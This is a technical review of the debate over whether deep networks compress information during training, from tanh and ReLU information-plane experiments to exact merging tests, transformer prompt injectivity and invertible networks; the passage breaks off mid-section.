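The dispute began when *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) tracked small networks on an artificial task. Each input was one of the 4,096 possible strings of 12 zeros and ones, all equally likely. Each string represented a pattern of points on a sphere, and its label (0 or 1) depended only on properties that stay the same when the sphere rotates. The patterns fall into 64 groups, each made up of patterns that are rotations of one another. A network could therefore merge all the patterns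 in each group without losing label information, and its representation would then hold at most log₂ 64 = 6 of the input's 12 bits.

The layers narrowed from 12 neurons to 2 and used the tanh function, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained the networks on 85% of the patterns with stochastic gradient descent and no explicit penalty on complexity. At many points during training, they ran all 4,096 patterns through each network. To measure information, they divided each neuron's range into 30 equal bins and treated two inputs as merged at a layer if each neuron's activation fell into the same bin for both inputs.

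They plotted the results in what they call the information plane. Its horizontal axis is I(X; T), the information a layer holds about the input, and its vertical axis is I(T; Y), the information it holds about the label. Each layer is a point that moves as the network trains. Averaged over 50 networks with different starting weights and training samples, the points moved in two phases. The information about the label rose during the fitting phase, which took a few hundred epochs (passes through the training data). The information about the input then fell during the compression phase, which lasted thousands of epochs.

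Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the second phase to randomness in training. Each training step uses a small batch of examples, so its direction is partly random. Once the training error is small, this randomness dominates, and the weights drift among the many settings that fit the data. They argued that most of these settings have compressed representations. The gradients became mostly noise after about 350 epochs, roughly when the layers began to lose information about the input. They believed that compression was "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting" in deep learning.

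One of their own results complicates this, because when they trained on only 5% of the patterns, about 200, the compression phase also removed a significant amount of information about the true label. They attributed most of the overfitting in this case to compression. On MNIST, they found the same change to mostly random steps in the gradients but did not measure the information in the layers.

### Replacing tanh with ReLU

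Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019; first version presented in 2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reran the experiment with the original code. They found the same two phases with tanh, then replaced tanh with ReLU in the hidden layers. They divided the range between the smallest and largest activations seen during training into 100 bins, because ReLU activations have no upper limit. In every ReLU layer, the information about the input rose throughout training.

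They also trained larger networks on MNIST, with a first hidden layer of 1,024 neurons and three more of 20 neurons each. They used a kernel density estimator, which places a small bell curve around each activation and measures how much the curves overlap. The tanh network compressed again. The ReLU network compressed only in its output layer, which used a sigmoid function that levels off at both ends, as tanh does. A third estimator, based on the distances between neighbouring activations, gave similar results.

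Saxe and colleagues found examples of all four combinations of compression and generalisation:

| Network | Information about the input falls? | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| tanh, usual training sample | yes | good |
| tanh, 30% of the patterns | yes | some overfitting |
| ReLU, usual training sample | no | good |
| Linear, 100 inputs and 100 training examples | no | severe overfitting |

The linear network has no activation function, so we can calculate exactly how much information it keeps about its input once we assume a fixed amount of noise in the activations. A different estimator would therefore not have changed that result.

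Experiments also contradicted the explanation that random training steps cause compression. Saxe and colleagues trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, in which each step uses all the training examples and involves no randomness. The tanh networks compressed about as much as before, and the ReLU networks still did not compress. The gradients also became mostly noise in networks that never compressed, so the shift to noisy gradients can't be the cause of compression.

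Saxe and colleagues also trained a linear network on 30 inputs that determined the target and 70 that were irrelevant to it. The total information about the input, I(X; T), rose during training, with no compression phase. Information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, while the network was still learning from the other 30. A network can therefore discard irrelevant information without any drop in the total, and a plot of I(X; T) would not show this.

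### The reply about estimators

Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen recount the rest of the exchange in *Information Bottleneck*. While Saxe and colleagues' paper was under review, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied on the public review site that its authors did not know how to estimate mutual information correctly, and gave an example of a ReLU network that did show both phases. Saxe and colleagues responded by adding the kernel and nearest-neighbour estimates, which still showed no compression with ReLU. In 2019 Noshad and colleagues applied another estimator, based on dependency graphs, to Saxe and colleagues' ReLU counterexample and found both phases.

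Later studies disagree on whether training includes a compression phase, in which networks lose information about their inputs. Of the 21 empirical studies that Lorenzen and colleagues list, six found a compression phase, six did not, and nine had mixed results. One of the six that found none, by Shwartz-Ziv and Alemi, examined infinitely wide networks.

### What the bins measure

The toy case with inputs 0 to 7 shows how such disagreements can arise. Suppose a hidden neuron subtracts 3.5 from the input, multiplies the result by a weight w and applies tanh. For any positive w, the output is positive exactly when the label is 1, so a later layer can label all eight inputs correctly. The eight outputs also all differ, so the true information they carry about the input is always 3 bits.

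The table shows what we would measure with 4, 30 and 2 billion equal bins between −1 and 1. Inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 give the same activations as inputs 7, 6, 5 and 4 respectively, but with the opposite sign.

| Weight | Activations for inputs 4, 5, 6 and 7 | 4 bins (bits) | 30 bins (bits) | 2 billion bins (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.15, 0.42, 0.64, 0.78 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
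| 1 | 0.46, 0.91, 0.99, 1.00 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 0.96, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

With a weight of 1, the same eight activations give 1.8, 2.5 or 3 bits, depending only on the bins. Weights usually grow during training, and going down the 30-bin column, the measured information rises and then falls. No inputs have merged and the labels have been right throughout, even though this pattern looks like a fitting phase followed by a compression phase. The measured information falls because a large weight saturates tanh, pushing nearly every activation close to −1 or 1, where the differences are too small to put activations in separate bins. Saxe and colleagues used a similar neuron, with inputs drawn from a bell curve, to explain their results.

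If we replace tanh with ReLU, the neuron maps inputs 0 to 3 to zero and keeps the other four distinct, so the true information is 2 bits for any positive weight. As the weight grows, the four positive activations move further apart, so the information measured with fixed-width bins rises to 2 bits and stays there. In this example, the binned measurements show compression only for the tanh neuron, even though it merges no inputs and the ReLU neuron merges half of them.

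*Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) shows that the true value of I(X; T) is infinite for almost every choice of weights when the inputs are continuous and the activation function is tanh, a sigmoid or leaky ReLU. (Leaky ReLU shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero.) With ReLU, I(X; T) can be finite, because the outputs can be limited to finitely many values.

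For a finite set of inputs, Amjad and Geiger show that I(X; T) changes only when two inputs merge, meaning they come to have identical activations, or when merged inputs separate. How far the activations move otherwise has no effect. With tanh, inputs almost never merge, as *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* points out, so the true value for the 4,096 patterns stays at 12 bits throughout training. The fall that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured must reflect something about the activations other than lost information.

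The number of neurons also limits the measured information. A layer with d neurons and m bins per neuron has m^d possible binned states, so its measured information can't exceed d · log₂ m bits. For two neurons with 30 bins each, the limit is 9.8 bits, so the layer would appear to have lost at least 2.2 of its 12 bits even if it had merged no inputs.

A similar problem arises if we assume that the activations are noisy. Saxe and colleagues describe linear networks that make identical predictions but have different measured information. For example, doubling the weights of the first layer and halving those of the second leaves every prediction unchanged, but makes the hidden activations larger relative to the assumed noise. If the network has one input and one hidden neuron, and the input and the noise both have a variance of 1, doubling the first weight from 1 to 2 raises the measured information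 from 0.5 to about 1.2 bits. The two networks have the same error on every data set, so the difference in measured information doesn't reflect any difference in how well they generalise.

### Noise inside the network

In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld and colleagues added a small random number to the output of every hidden neuron, during training and afterwards. Later layers receive the noisy values, so they cannot distinguish inputs whose activations differ by much less than the noise. The mutual information I(X; T) is then finite and depends on the weights.

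Networks with added noise resemble ordinary ones if the noise is small. On MNIST, a convolutional network without noise made about 50 errors on the validation images. With noise of standard deviation 0.05 or 0.1 it made 50 or 51, but with 0.5 it made about 2,200.

Estimating the information still takes a lot of computation. Because the noise follows a known bell curve, the distribution of a layer's activations is a mixture of bell curves, one centred on each noiseless activation. Goldfeld and colleagues proved that their estimate approaches the true value as the number of samples grows, but the number needed rises exponentially with the width of the layer. Their theorem required 4 billion samples for an error of 10% of the vertical scale in one of their plots. They used 4 million and checked that adding more did not change the result.

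Goldfeld and colleagues used a single tanh neuron to show why the information falls. They gave it four inputs: −3, −1 and 1, which share a label, and 3, which has the other. Noise added to the neuron's output spreads the values for each input into a bell curve. At first, training moves the four curves apart. If they don't overlap, the output identifies the input and carries 2 bits of information about it. As the weight grows further, tanh pushes the activations of −3, −1 and 1 together near −1, and their curves begin to overlap. Once these three curves coincide, the output can only be used to determine whether the input was 3, and the information drops to 0.81 bits. With more noise, the three curves overlap from the start, so the information rises as the two labels separate and doesn't fall later.

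The same thing happened in the 12-bit task with tanh and a noise level of 0.005. In the fifth layer, which has three neurons, the information rose until epoch 28 while the activations spread out. It began to fall around epoch 80, when activations of inputs with the same label started to cluster, and fell further as tanh pushed the clusters into opposite corners of the cube of possible activations.

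To test whether clustering caused the compression, Goldfeld and colleagues trained the same network with a penalty that keeps the weight matrices close to orthonormal, which prevents most neurons from saturating. The clusters did not form, and there was no compression apart from small fluctuations early on. Test accuracy was 98% with the penalty and 97% without it. Without the penalty, the test loss began to rise at about epoch 3,200, while two of the layers were still compressing. The penalised network's test loss did not rise. This is only one comparison, and the penalty may have helped in other ways, but the network did not need compression to generalise well.

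Goldfeld and colleagues found almost no compression in the ReLU version. ReLU maps negative values to zero but lets positive ones spread without limit, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. However, compression can occur without a function that levels off at both ends. In a small example with leaky ReLU, the information fell when training moved the inputs with one label onto the flatter part of the function, which brought their activations closer together. A purely linear version of the 12-bit network, with a test accuracy of only 89%, also compressed because it projected the inputs onto fewer dimensions and formed clusters there.

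These results also explain the original measurements. In the noisy networks, the binned information differed in value from I(X; T) but rose and fell at the same times. Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that the earlier studies had measured clustering. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had therefore detected a real change in their networks, but not a loss of information.

Goldfeld and colleagues found that inputs can cluster without merging in a larger MNIST network without noise. They sorted each neuron's activations into just two bins, one for positive values and one for the rest. The measured information still stayed near its maximum of log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, throughout training, so nearly all of the 10,000 images had different patterns of bins. Meanwhile, the binned entropy of most individual neurons in the third layer gradually fell, and images of the same digit moved closer together relative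 to images of different digits. A wide layer has so many combinations of bins that each neuron can become less informative without any two images sharing a combination.

### Exact information in low-precision networks

Lorenzen and colleagues calculated I(X; T) exactly, without binning activations or adding noise. They used networks that round each activation to one of 256 evenly spaced values (8 bits) before passing it to the next layer, both during training and afterwards, so inputs with the same rounded activations have truly merged.

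Rounding each neuron's activation to 8 bits doesn't force the hidden layers to merge inputs in the 12-bit task, because even three neurons have 256³, or about 17 million, possible combinations for only 4,096 inputs. But the output layer's two probabilities must add up to 1, so that layer has only about 256 possible states and can hold at most 8 of the 12 bits.

Lorenzen and colleagues trained the 12-bit network for 8,000 epochs, 50 times with tanh and 50 times with ReLU. Its accuracy was similar to that of ordinary networks. They also trained several ReLU networks on MNIST, including one with hidden layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 neurons.

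| Network | Information about the input in hidden layers | In the output layer |
|---|---|---|
| tanh, 12-bit task | falls in the last hidden layer, nearly constant in the others | falls |
| ReLU, 12-bit task | does not fall | falls |
| ReLU, MNIST, narrowing to 2 neurons | falls slightly around epoch 1,500 | falls |
| ReLU, MNIST, four layers of 10 neurons | stays near its maximum | falls |

This is the most direct evidence about whether training causes merging, and it partly supports each side. The fall in information in the last tanh layer can't be a measurement error, because the later layers received only the rounded values. But the other tanh layers lost almost no information, whereas Lorenzen and colleagues saw two phases in every layer when they measured an ordinary tanh network with 30 bins. The ReLU result agrees with Saxe and colleagues for the 12-bit task, but the narrow MNIST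 network shows that ReLU layers can also compress when they have very few neurons.

How much a network merges distinct inputs depends on the precision of its activations. With 32-bit activations, the usual precision, networks lost almost no information between layers. With 4-bit activations, more layers lost information, and the plots looked like those from the original experiments with bins. But the 4-bit networks also fitted the data slightly less well, which suggests that coarse bins throw away detail that an ordinary network uses.

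Binning caused an even clearer error in ordinary ReLU networks. With 30 bins, a later layer sometimes appeared to hold more information about the label than an earlier one, which the data processing inequality rules out for the network's true activations.

In another experiment, Lorenzen and colleagues trained the 8-bit networks on shuffled labels for 1,000 epochs before switching to the correct ones. During the first stage, information about the input rose in every layer where they could see a change. In the hidden layers, especially those with ReLU, information about the true labels also rose, although the networks had not seen those labels. A layer that distinguishes more inputs usually carries more information about any label that depends on them. The networks' accuracy on the true labels did not improve, because the later layers had not learned to use this information.

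The MNIST networks trained by Lorenzen and colleagues give no sign that merging inputs is necessary for generalisation, although the experiments were not designed to test whether it helps. The network that narrowed to two neurons merged inputs in its hidden layers and reached an accuracy of about 90%. Two others, one with four layers of ten neurons and one small convolutional network, merged almost no inputs before the output layer and reached about 95% or more. Since the networks also differ in size and design, we can't attribute the difference in accuracy to merging. Lorenzen and colleagues conclude that the compression phase depends on the architecture, and that information measurements are of limited use for larger networks because these networks lose so little information.

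### A measure of how features combine

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, responded to the ReLU results by changing what they measured. In place of I(X; T), they use the quantity

complexity = (1 / 2N) · Σ [ I(Xᵢ; Q) + I(X₋ᵢ; Q) ]

where N is the number of input features, Xᵢ is one feature and X₋ᵢ is all the others. Q describes how the network's predictions and the correct labels occur together, with more weight on combinations that are more common than chance would predict. If the network is always right, Q is simply the label.

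The complexity is low if the features determine the label only in combination, which Westphal and colleagues call synergy. Suppose the input is two fair coin tosses. If the label is whether the two tosses differ, neither toss alone gives any information about it, and the complexity is 0 bits. If the label is the result of the first toss, the complexity is 0.5 bits. Both labels divide the four possible inputs into two groups of two, so a network that outputs either one loses 1 bit about the input. A fall in this complexity therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the network is merging more inputs.

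The measure also has no separate value for each hidden layer, because it depends only on the inputs, the predictions and the labels. Westphal and colleagues' proof implies that the complexity never exceeds I(X; T) in a network with perfect accuracy. It can therefore be low even if the hidden layers keep every input distinct.

In the 12-bit task, the complexity fell during training for all five activation functions tested (tanh, ReLU, leaky ReLU, and two smooth relatives of ReLU, softplus and swish). The original measure fell only with tanh. On CIFAR-10, the complexity also fell in ReLU image networks of 20 to 110 layers, although in the 20-layer network it declined steadily rather than in two phases. When BERT, a language model, was trained further to classify news headlines, the curves varied widely between runs unless the model was first trained on random labels for three epochs.

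Westphal and colleagues estimated these values with bins, so the results may depend on bin size, although they report that a second estimator reproduced them. They first reduced each image's 3,072 colour values to 50 components to make the calculation manageable. They also rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1, so the plots show when the complexity fell but not by how many bits.

They compared the generalisation gap with a measure of synergy other than the complexity described above. They trained networks of eight depths, from 20 to 110 layers, on randomly cropped and mirrored CIFAR-10 images. For each network, they trained a second one to predict its outputs from the original images. The second network's loss indicates how much the first network's output depends on the combination of the image and its random changes. When this loss was higher, the first network's generalisation gap tended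 to be smaller, with a correlation of −0.79.

This correlation is strong, but it comes from trained networks of different depths, and depth may affect both quantities. It does not show that networks whose complexity falls more during training generalise better. Westphal and colleagues also did not test whether training a network to have more synergy shrinks its generalisation gap.

### Compression in language models

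Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, looked for the two phases in large language models. They ran 10,000 samples of web text through OLMo2, a family of models whose developers released saved copies from different stages of training. Binning every neuron would take too much memory at this scale, so they instead scaled each activation vector to length one and compared its direction with a set of random directions. Each vector counted partly towards several of these directions, and more towards the closer ones. The entropy of the resulting distribution, averaged over layers and scaled to lie between 0 and 1, indicates how widely the activations spread.

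From this they calculated what they call complexity, the information that the activations hold about the current token, and expressivity, the information that the activations hold about the next token. In the 7-billion-parameter model, expressivity rose first. Complexity then fell slowly for most of the rest of training, starting at about the time the prediction loss levelled off. The 32-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern. The 1-billion-parameter model completed the first phase but then fluctuated without compressing much.

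"Input" has a narrower meaning here than in the earlier experiments. A language model's input is the whole text so far, which is too varied for this method, so Conklin and colleagues measured information about only the current token or a run of up to four tokens. Suppose two words each appear in two contexts. If the direction of the activations depends only on the word, it carries 1 bit about the word. If training makes the direction depend almost entirely on the context, the measured information falls to nearly zero, but small differences may still keep all four combinations of word and context distinct. The measured fall is therefore compatible with Nikolaou and colleagues' finding that language models give distinct prompts distinct hidden states.

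When Conklin and colleagues instead measured runs of three or four tokens, information about the following tokens fell along with information about the preceding ones. They suggest this happens because both come from the same kind of text, so a model can't easily compress one without the other. In these cases, compression removed some of the information the model needs for prediction, at least by this measure.

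They then compared 47 finished models from six families with their average scores on six benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Quantity | Correlation with benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Information about the current token (complexity) | −0.38 |
| Information about the next token (expressivity) | 0.08 |
| Expressivity divided by complexity | 0.52 |
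| Information about which reply people prefer | 0.76 |

Models that held less information about the current token tended to score higher, but the relation was weak. The ratio was a better predictor, although it did not predict scores on the instruction-following benchmark. The best predictor was how well the activations distinguished replies that human raters preferred from those they rejected, so the kind of information a model retained was more closely related to its score than the amount.

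Conklin and colleagues did not compare benchmark scores with performance on the training data, so none of these correlations involves a generalisation gap. A benchmark score depends on both how well a model has learned and how well its learning carries over to new questions. The 47 models differ in size, training text and later fine-tuning, any of which could affect both compression and scores. The researchers also calculated correlations that adjust for the number of parameters, but these do not account for the other differences. They suggest using the ratio to decide when to stop training or which saved copy of a model to keep, and leave testing this to future work.

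## Counting exact merging in trained networks

Binning activations or adding noise to them can make two inputs look merged when their activations differ slightly. For some networks, researchers have tested for exact merging, either by solving for a second input with the same output or by proving that none exists. The results depend heavily on the network's design. ReLU layers usually merge some inputs, transformers almost never merge two prompts, and a few image classifiers merge nothing until their last steps.

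### How a ReLU network merges inputs

A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs zero if the sum is negative. Among inputs that activate the same neurons, the whole network is therefore a linear function plus a constant. Each such group of inputs fills a flat-sided part of input space, which researchers call a linear region. A network can merge inputs in three ways:

- It can set negative values to zero.
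- It can map inputs to fewer dimensions. A layer that outputs only x₁ + x₂ gives (1, 3) and (2, 2) the same value.
- It can fold input space, so that two separate linear regions produce some of the same outputs.

Beshkov (2025), in *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks*, groups zeroing with the loss of dimensions, because either can leave the network's output unchanged when the input moves in some direction within a region. Beshkov proves that every merger in a ReLU network comes from such a direction or from a fold.

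Two neurons are enough to show the difference in the toy case, where the inputs are 0 to 7 and the label is 1 for inputs of 4 or more. Let u = ReLU(x − 3.5) and v = ReLU(3.5 − x).

| Output | Merged inputs | Label information loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| u alone | 0, 1, 2 and 3 | 0 |
| u and v together | none | 0 |
| u − v | none | 0 |
| u + v | 0 with 7, 1 with 6, 2 with 5, 3 with 4 | 1 |

As in the earlier comparison with tanh, zeroing merges four inputs that share a label. The sum u + v equals the distance from 3.5, so it merges each input with one on the other side of 3.5, which has the other label. The difference u − v also reduces two numbers to one, but it equals x − 3.5, so it merges no inputs. A layer can therefore have fewer outputs than inputs without merging any of the values that reach it.

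Folding can also be useful. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and the task is to classify whether they differ. The sum ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) folds (0, 1) onto (1, 0), and both have the same label. Beshkov shows that a network can solve this task either by folding or by ignoring a direction.

### Counting the folds

Beshkov's method finds folds by solving equations. It first lists the linear regions that contain at least one point from a data set, with the inequalities that mark each region's boundaries and the linear function the network computes there. For a data point in one region, it then searches another region for a point with the same output. This search is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve efficiently.

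For u + v, the input 7 gives an output of 3.5. Below 3.5, the network computes 3.5 − x, which equals 3.5 when x = 0. This solution lies below 3.5, so the two regions overlap. For u − v, the network computes x − 3.5 everywhere, so the only solution is 7 itself, which lies outside the lower region, and the regions do not overlap.

The method needs no bins and no rule for when two outputs are close enough to count as equal. To save time, it skips pairs further apart than a set distance, so it can miss some overlaps.

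Beshkov used it to compare networks before and after training. The data came from four nested spheres with radii of 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, and the label alternated from one sphere to the next. The task had three versions, which used circles in a plane, ordinary spheres, and their equivalent in four dimensions. For each version, Beshkov trained ten networks, each with five hidden layers of 25 neurons and two outputs, on 500 points from each sphere.

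The number of overlapping regions tended to rise with training, but the increase was statistically significant only for the ordinary and four-dimensional spheres. Their volume fell, because training left the networks with smaller linear regions. Whether training increased merging therefore depends on whether we count the regions or measure their volume. Similarly, count loss and input information loss can rank the same functions differently by how much they lose.

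In the network that Beshkov plotted layer by layer, only the last layer had overlaps. That layer produces the two class scores, and no continuous function can map a whole sphere to two numbers without merging some of its points. So some points within the ordinary sphere, and some within the four-dimensional one, had to merge by the output, whether or not the network was trained. Beshkov did not compare the number of overlaps with a generalisation gap, so the experiment does not show whether the extra overlaps helped.

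Researchers had used distances between activations to count the separate pieces and holes in data such as nine disks inside a larger disk, and found that the first few layers of a trained network removed most of them. Beshkov reproduced this result, then counted again using only exact overlaps and found that the pieces and holes disappeared much more gradually. The early layers had apparently moved parts of the data close together without joining them.

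The method has two other sources of error. It ignores regions with no data points, so it misses any merger with an input there. It also accepts any matching point within a region, even one the data source would never produce. The method also requires too much computation when inputs have many dimensions, as photographs do.

### How wide a random layer must be

Mathematicians can work out when a single ReLU layer with random weights stops merging inputs. To keep all inputs distinct, a ReLU layer must have at least n neurons active in every direction, where n is the number of input dimensions. A neuron that is active in one direction is inactive in the opposite one, so the layer needs at least 2n neurons, as Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues proved in *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (2021). A layer with exactly 2n neurons can keep all inputs distinct only if its neurons come in opposite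 pairs, like ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x).

A layer with random weights must be much wider to avoid merging inputs. Each neuron is active in half of all directions, so 2n neurons give n active ones on average, but many directions have fewer. Whether the layer merges inputs depends on the direction with the fewest active neurons. Puthawala and colleagues studied layers without biases whose weights are drawn independently from a bell curve. They showed that, as n grows large, such a layer almost certainly merges some inputs if it has fewer than about 3.4 outputs per input, and almost certainly merges none if it has more than 10.5.

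In October 2026, *The injectivity threshold of a Gaussian ReLU layer* closed most of the gap. It proved that the ratio of neurons to inputs has a single sharp threshold, which is at least 4 and less than 7. As n grows, the probability that the layer merges nothing tends to zero below the threshold and to one above it. Numerical calculations put the threshold near 6.698, as methods from statistical physics had predicted. At that ratio, a layer with 1,000 inputs has about 6,700 neurons. About 3,350 of them are active in a typical direction, but only about 1,000 in the worst one.

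Many ReLU layers have no more outputs than inputs, so they must merge something. But these results cover every possible list of n numbers, and real data may avoid the mergers. For example, Puthawala and colleagues describe a layer that applies ReLU to each number in its input separately, which merges many inputs but none whose values are all positive. Training also changes the weights, so we can't use the threshold for random weights to work out how much a trained layer merges.

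Leaky ReLU and tanh merge nothing themselves, so whoever designs the network decides before training whether the activation function can merge inputs.

### Why transformers keep prompts distinct

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that transformers almost never merge prompts. Their proof relies on the facts that for any two prompts, some choice of weights separates them, and that training does not undo the separation.

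The first step is to find weights that separate two prompts. If the prompts differ in their last token, switching off the rest of the network makes the state depend only on that token and its position. If they differ earlier, one attention head, a component that copies information between positions, can be set to bring the first differing token to the end.

They then show that training has zero probability of moving the weights into the set that merges the prompts, because that set has no volume. A gradient step maps each setting of the weights to another. It can stretch and bend the space of weights, but it cannot flatten a region that has volume into one that has none. If the weights before a step come from a continuous distribution, so do the weights after it, and the probability of landing in the merging set stays at zero. This holds whichever training examples each step uses.

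The theorem requires smooth activation functions, a finite vocabulary, a limit on prompt length, a continuous distribution of starting weights and a finite number of training steps of limited size. It holds whatever text the model learns to predict. A transformer trained on randomly shuffled answers would therefore keep its prompts distinct, as would one trained on real text or one not trained at all. Exact merging in the last-token state therefore cannot explain why one of these models generalises and another does not.

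The theorem also assumes that the model computes with exact real numbers. Actual models round, so their hidden states can take only finitely many values, and some prompts must merge. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the hidden state can take at most 2^65,536 values. Once prompts reach about 3,900 tokens, there are more possible prompts than values. Almost all of these prompts are gibberish, though, so this is little evidence about whether the prompts that people write merge.

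### Searching for collisions between prompts

Nikolaou and colleagues tested real models on 100,000 prompts drawn from Wikipedia, web pages, computer code and a mixed text collection. They compared the last-token states of all pairs of prompts, about 5 billion in total, and counted a collision if two states were less than 10^-6 apart. They found no collisions at any layer. The table shows the distance between the closest pair in four of the models.

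| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

Random sampling might miss the most similar prompts, so they also took the ten prompts whose states were closest to another prompt's and added every token in the vocabulary to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs for each of GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, and again none collided.

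The result led to an algorithm for recovering prompts from the hidden states at every position in one layer. The algorithm tries candidate tokens for the first position until one reproduces the observed state, then repeats this for each later position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's states, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Nobody has yet found an efficient way to do this from the last state alone, although that state almost surely identifies the prompt.

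The proof doesn't cover quantisation, which stores numbers at low precision to save memory. The effect of quantisation depends on which numbers are rounded. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of several models to 4 or 8 bits and found no collisions. The rounded weights define a slightly different network, but its activations can still take a huge number of values.

Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, rounded the hidden states themselves. No prompts collided at full precision or at 8 bits, but rounding to 4 bits made 1,713 pairs of prompts collide in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers.

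Von Strauss also derived a condition under which rounding creates no collisions. If the rounding step is δ, each number moves by at most δ/2, so a state with d numbers moves by at most √d · δ/2. Two states can collide only if their combined movement covers the distance between them. Rounding is therefore safe if δ is less than the smallest distance between any two states divided by √d. For states with 4,096 numbers and a smallest distance of 0.62, any step below about 0.0097 is safe. Larger steps may also be safe, because the condition allows for every number moving in the worst possible direction.

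### How far apart the states are

Raw distances between states are hard to compare across layers because the states usually get longer with depth. Von Strauss therefore divided each distance by the average length of the states in that layer. These adjusted distances stayed roughly constant from layer to layer for the most similar prompts in the Llama and Qwen models. They were similar within each model family and generally larger in the Llama models.

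A second measure is the distance between the states of two prompts of equal length, divided by the number of tokens that differ. In the pairs with the lowest values, this ratio tended to fall as prompts got longer, so changing one token in a long prompt can move the last state very little.

Von Strauss also trained a small GPT-2 from scratch and tracked both measures during training. On the first measure, 1% of prompts had a nearest neighbour closer than about 0.2 times the average length of a state. The corresponding threshold for the second measure was about 0.002 per differing token. Both thresholds stayed steady, so the model learned to predict text without noticeably moving the states of its most similar prompts closer together.

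Distinct hidden states are not evidence that a model has learned anything. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* illustrates this with an experiment that used flexible functions to translate a language model's hidden states into the steps of an algorithm for working out who receives something in a sentence that names two people. To test a translation, the researchers replaced part of a hidden state with the corresponding part from another sentence and checked whether the model's answer changed as it would under the algorithm. The translations passed this test perfectly even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task. These models' hidden states still kept the information from the sentence, and the flexible functions interpreted it.

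### Reconstructing the input from a layer

No comparable theorem exists for image networks, so researchers often try to reconstruct a layer's input from its output. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, did this one layer at a time in nine networks trained on ImageNet. A convolutional layer computes its output at each position from a small patch of its input. For each layer, they took patches from 40,000 images and trained a linear decoder to predict each patch from the layer's output at that position.

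They then tested the decoder on 8,000 other images and measured R², the fraction of the variation in the patches that it reproduced. An R² of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the decoder did no better than always guessing the average patch.

In seven of the nine networks, R² fell from about 1 in the first layer that reads patches larger than one pixel to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last such layer, mainly because the layers had too few outputs to reconstruct their patches well. In ResNet50, four layers each turn a patch of 1,152 numbers into 128 outputs, and their R² values were 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38. The patches in the layer that scored 0.85 were easier to reconstruct because nearly all their variation lay in about 450 directions, compared with roughly 870 to 970 in the other three layers.

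To separate the effect of training from the effect of design, Spiridonov and colleagues replaced each layer's weights with random ones and trained a new decoder. They tested 13 networks, adding four trained on CIFAR images to the earlier nine. Trained weights gave a lower average R² than random weights in 10 of the 13, but the difference was usually small, ranging from 0.10 lower in AlexNet to 0.04 higher in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. By this measure, most of the information loss comes from decisions made before training, such as how many outputs each layer has.

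A low R² does not prove that a layer merged any inputs, because the decoder may be too weak to tell them apart. In the toy case, a function that outputs the distance from 3.6 gives all eight inputs different values, so a lookup table would recover every input. But the best linear decoder has an R² of less than 0.01, because inputs on opposite sides of 3.6 can have similar outputs. For example, inputs 0 and 7 give 3.6 and 3.4, and inputs 1 and 6 give 2.6 and 2.4.

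A high R² does not rule out merging either. Rounding each input down to an even number merges all eight inputs in pairs, yet a linear decoder that adds 0.5 to the output predicts the original inputs with an R² of 0.95.

Spiridonov and colleagues found that larger decoders often recovered more where a layer had fewer outputs than its patches had directions of variation, so they treat their values as lower limits on what a better decoder could recover. Neighbouring patches also overlap, so information missing from one output may be present in the next. A good score in a deep layer means only that we can recover that layer's input, not the original photograph.

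### Networks that are invertible by design

The surest way to know that hidden layers merge no inputs is to design them so that merging is impossible. In *i-RevNet*, Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) built such a network for ImageNet to test the common belief that image classifiers succeed by gradually discarding irrelevant details. That belief seemed to fit the difficulty of recovering images from hidden layers.

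Each block of an i-RevNet splits its input into two halves, a and b. It passes b on unchanged and replaces a with a + F(b), where F is a small network that may merge distinct inputs. To undo the block, we compute F(b) from b and subtract it. Suppose a is 5, b is −3 and F is ReLU. The block outputs −3 and 5 + 0 = 5. ReLU maps every negative number to 0, but the block also passes on −3 itself, so it loses no information.

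Ordinary networks also shrink the image as they go, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each small square. An i-RevNet instead rearranges the pixels into a grid half as wide and half as tall, with four times as many values at each position.

Jacobsen and colleagues trained two versions of their network. One first adds channels filled with zeros, which makes its layers wider. The other keeps exactly as many numbers in every layer as the image has. They compared both with a standard ResNet and with a RevNet, which uses similar blocks but shrinks the image in ways that lose information. The error is the percentage of ImageNet validation images for which the network's top choice among 1,000 classes was wrong.

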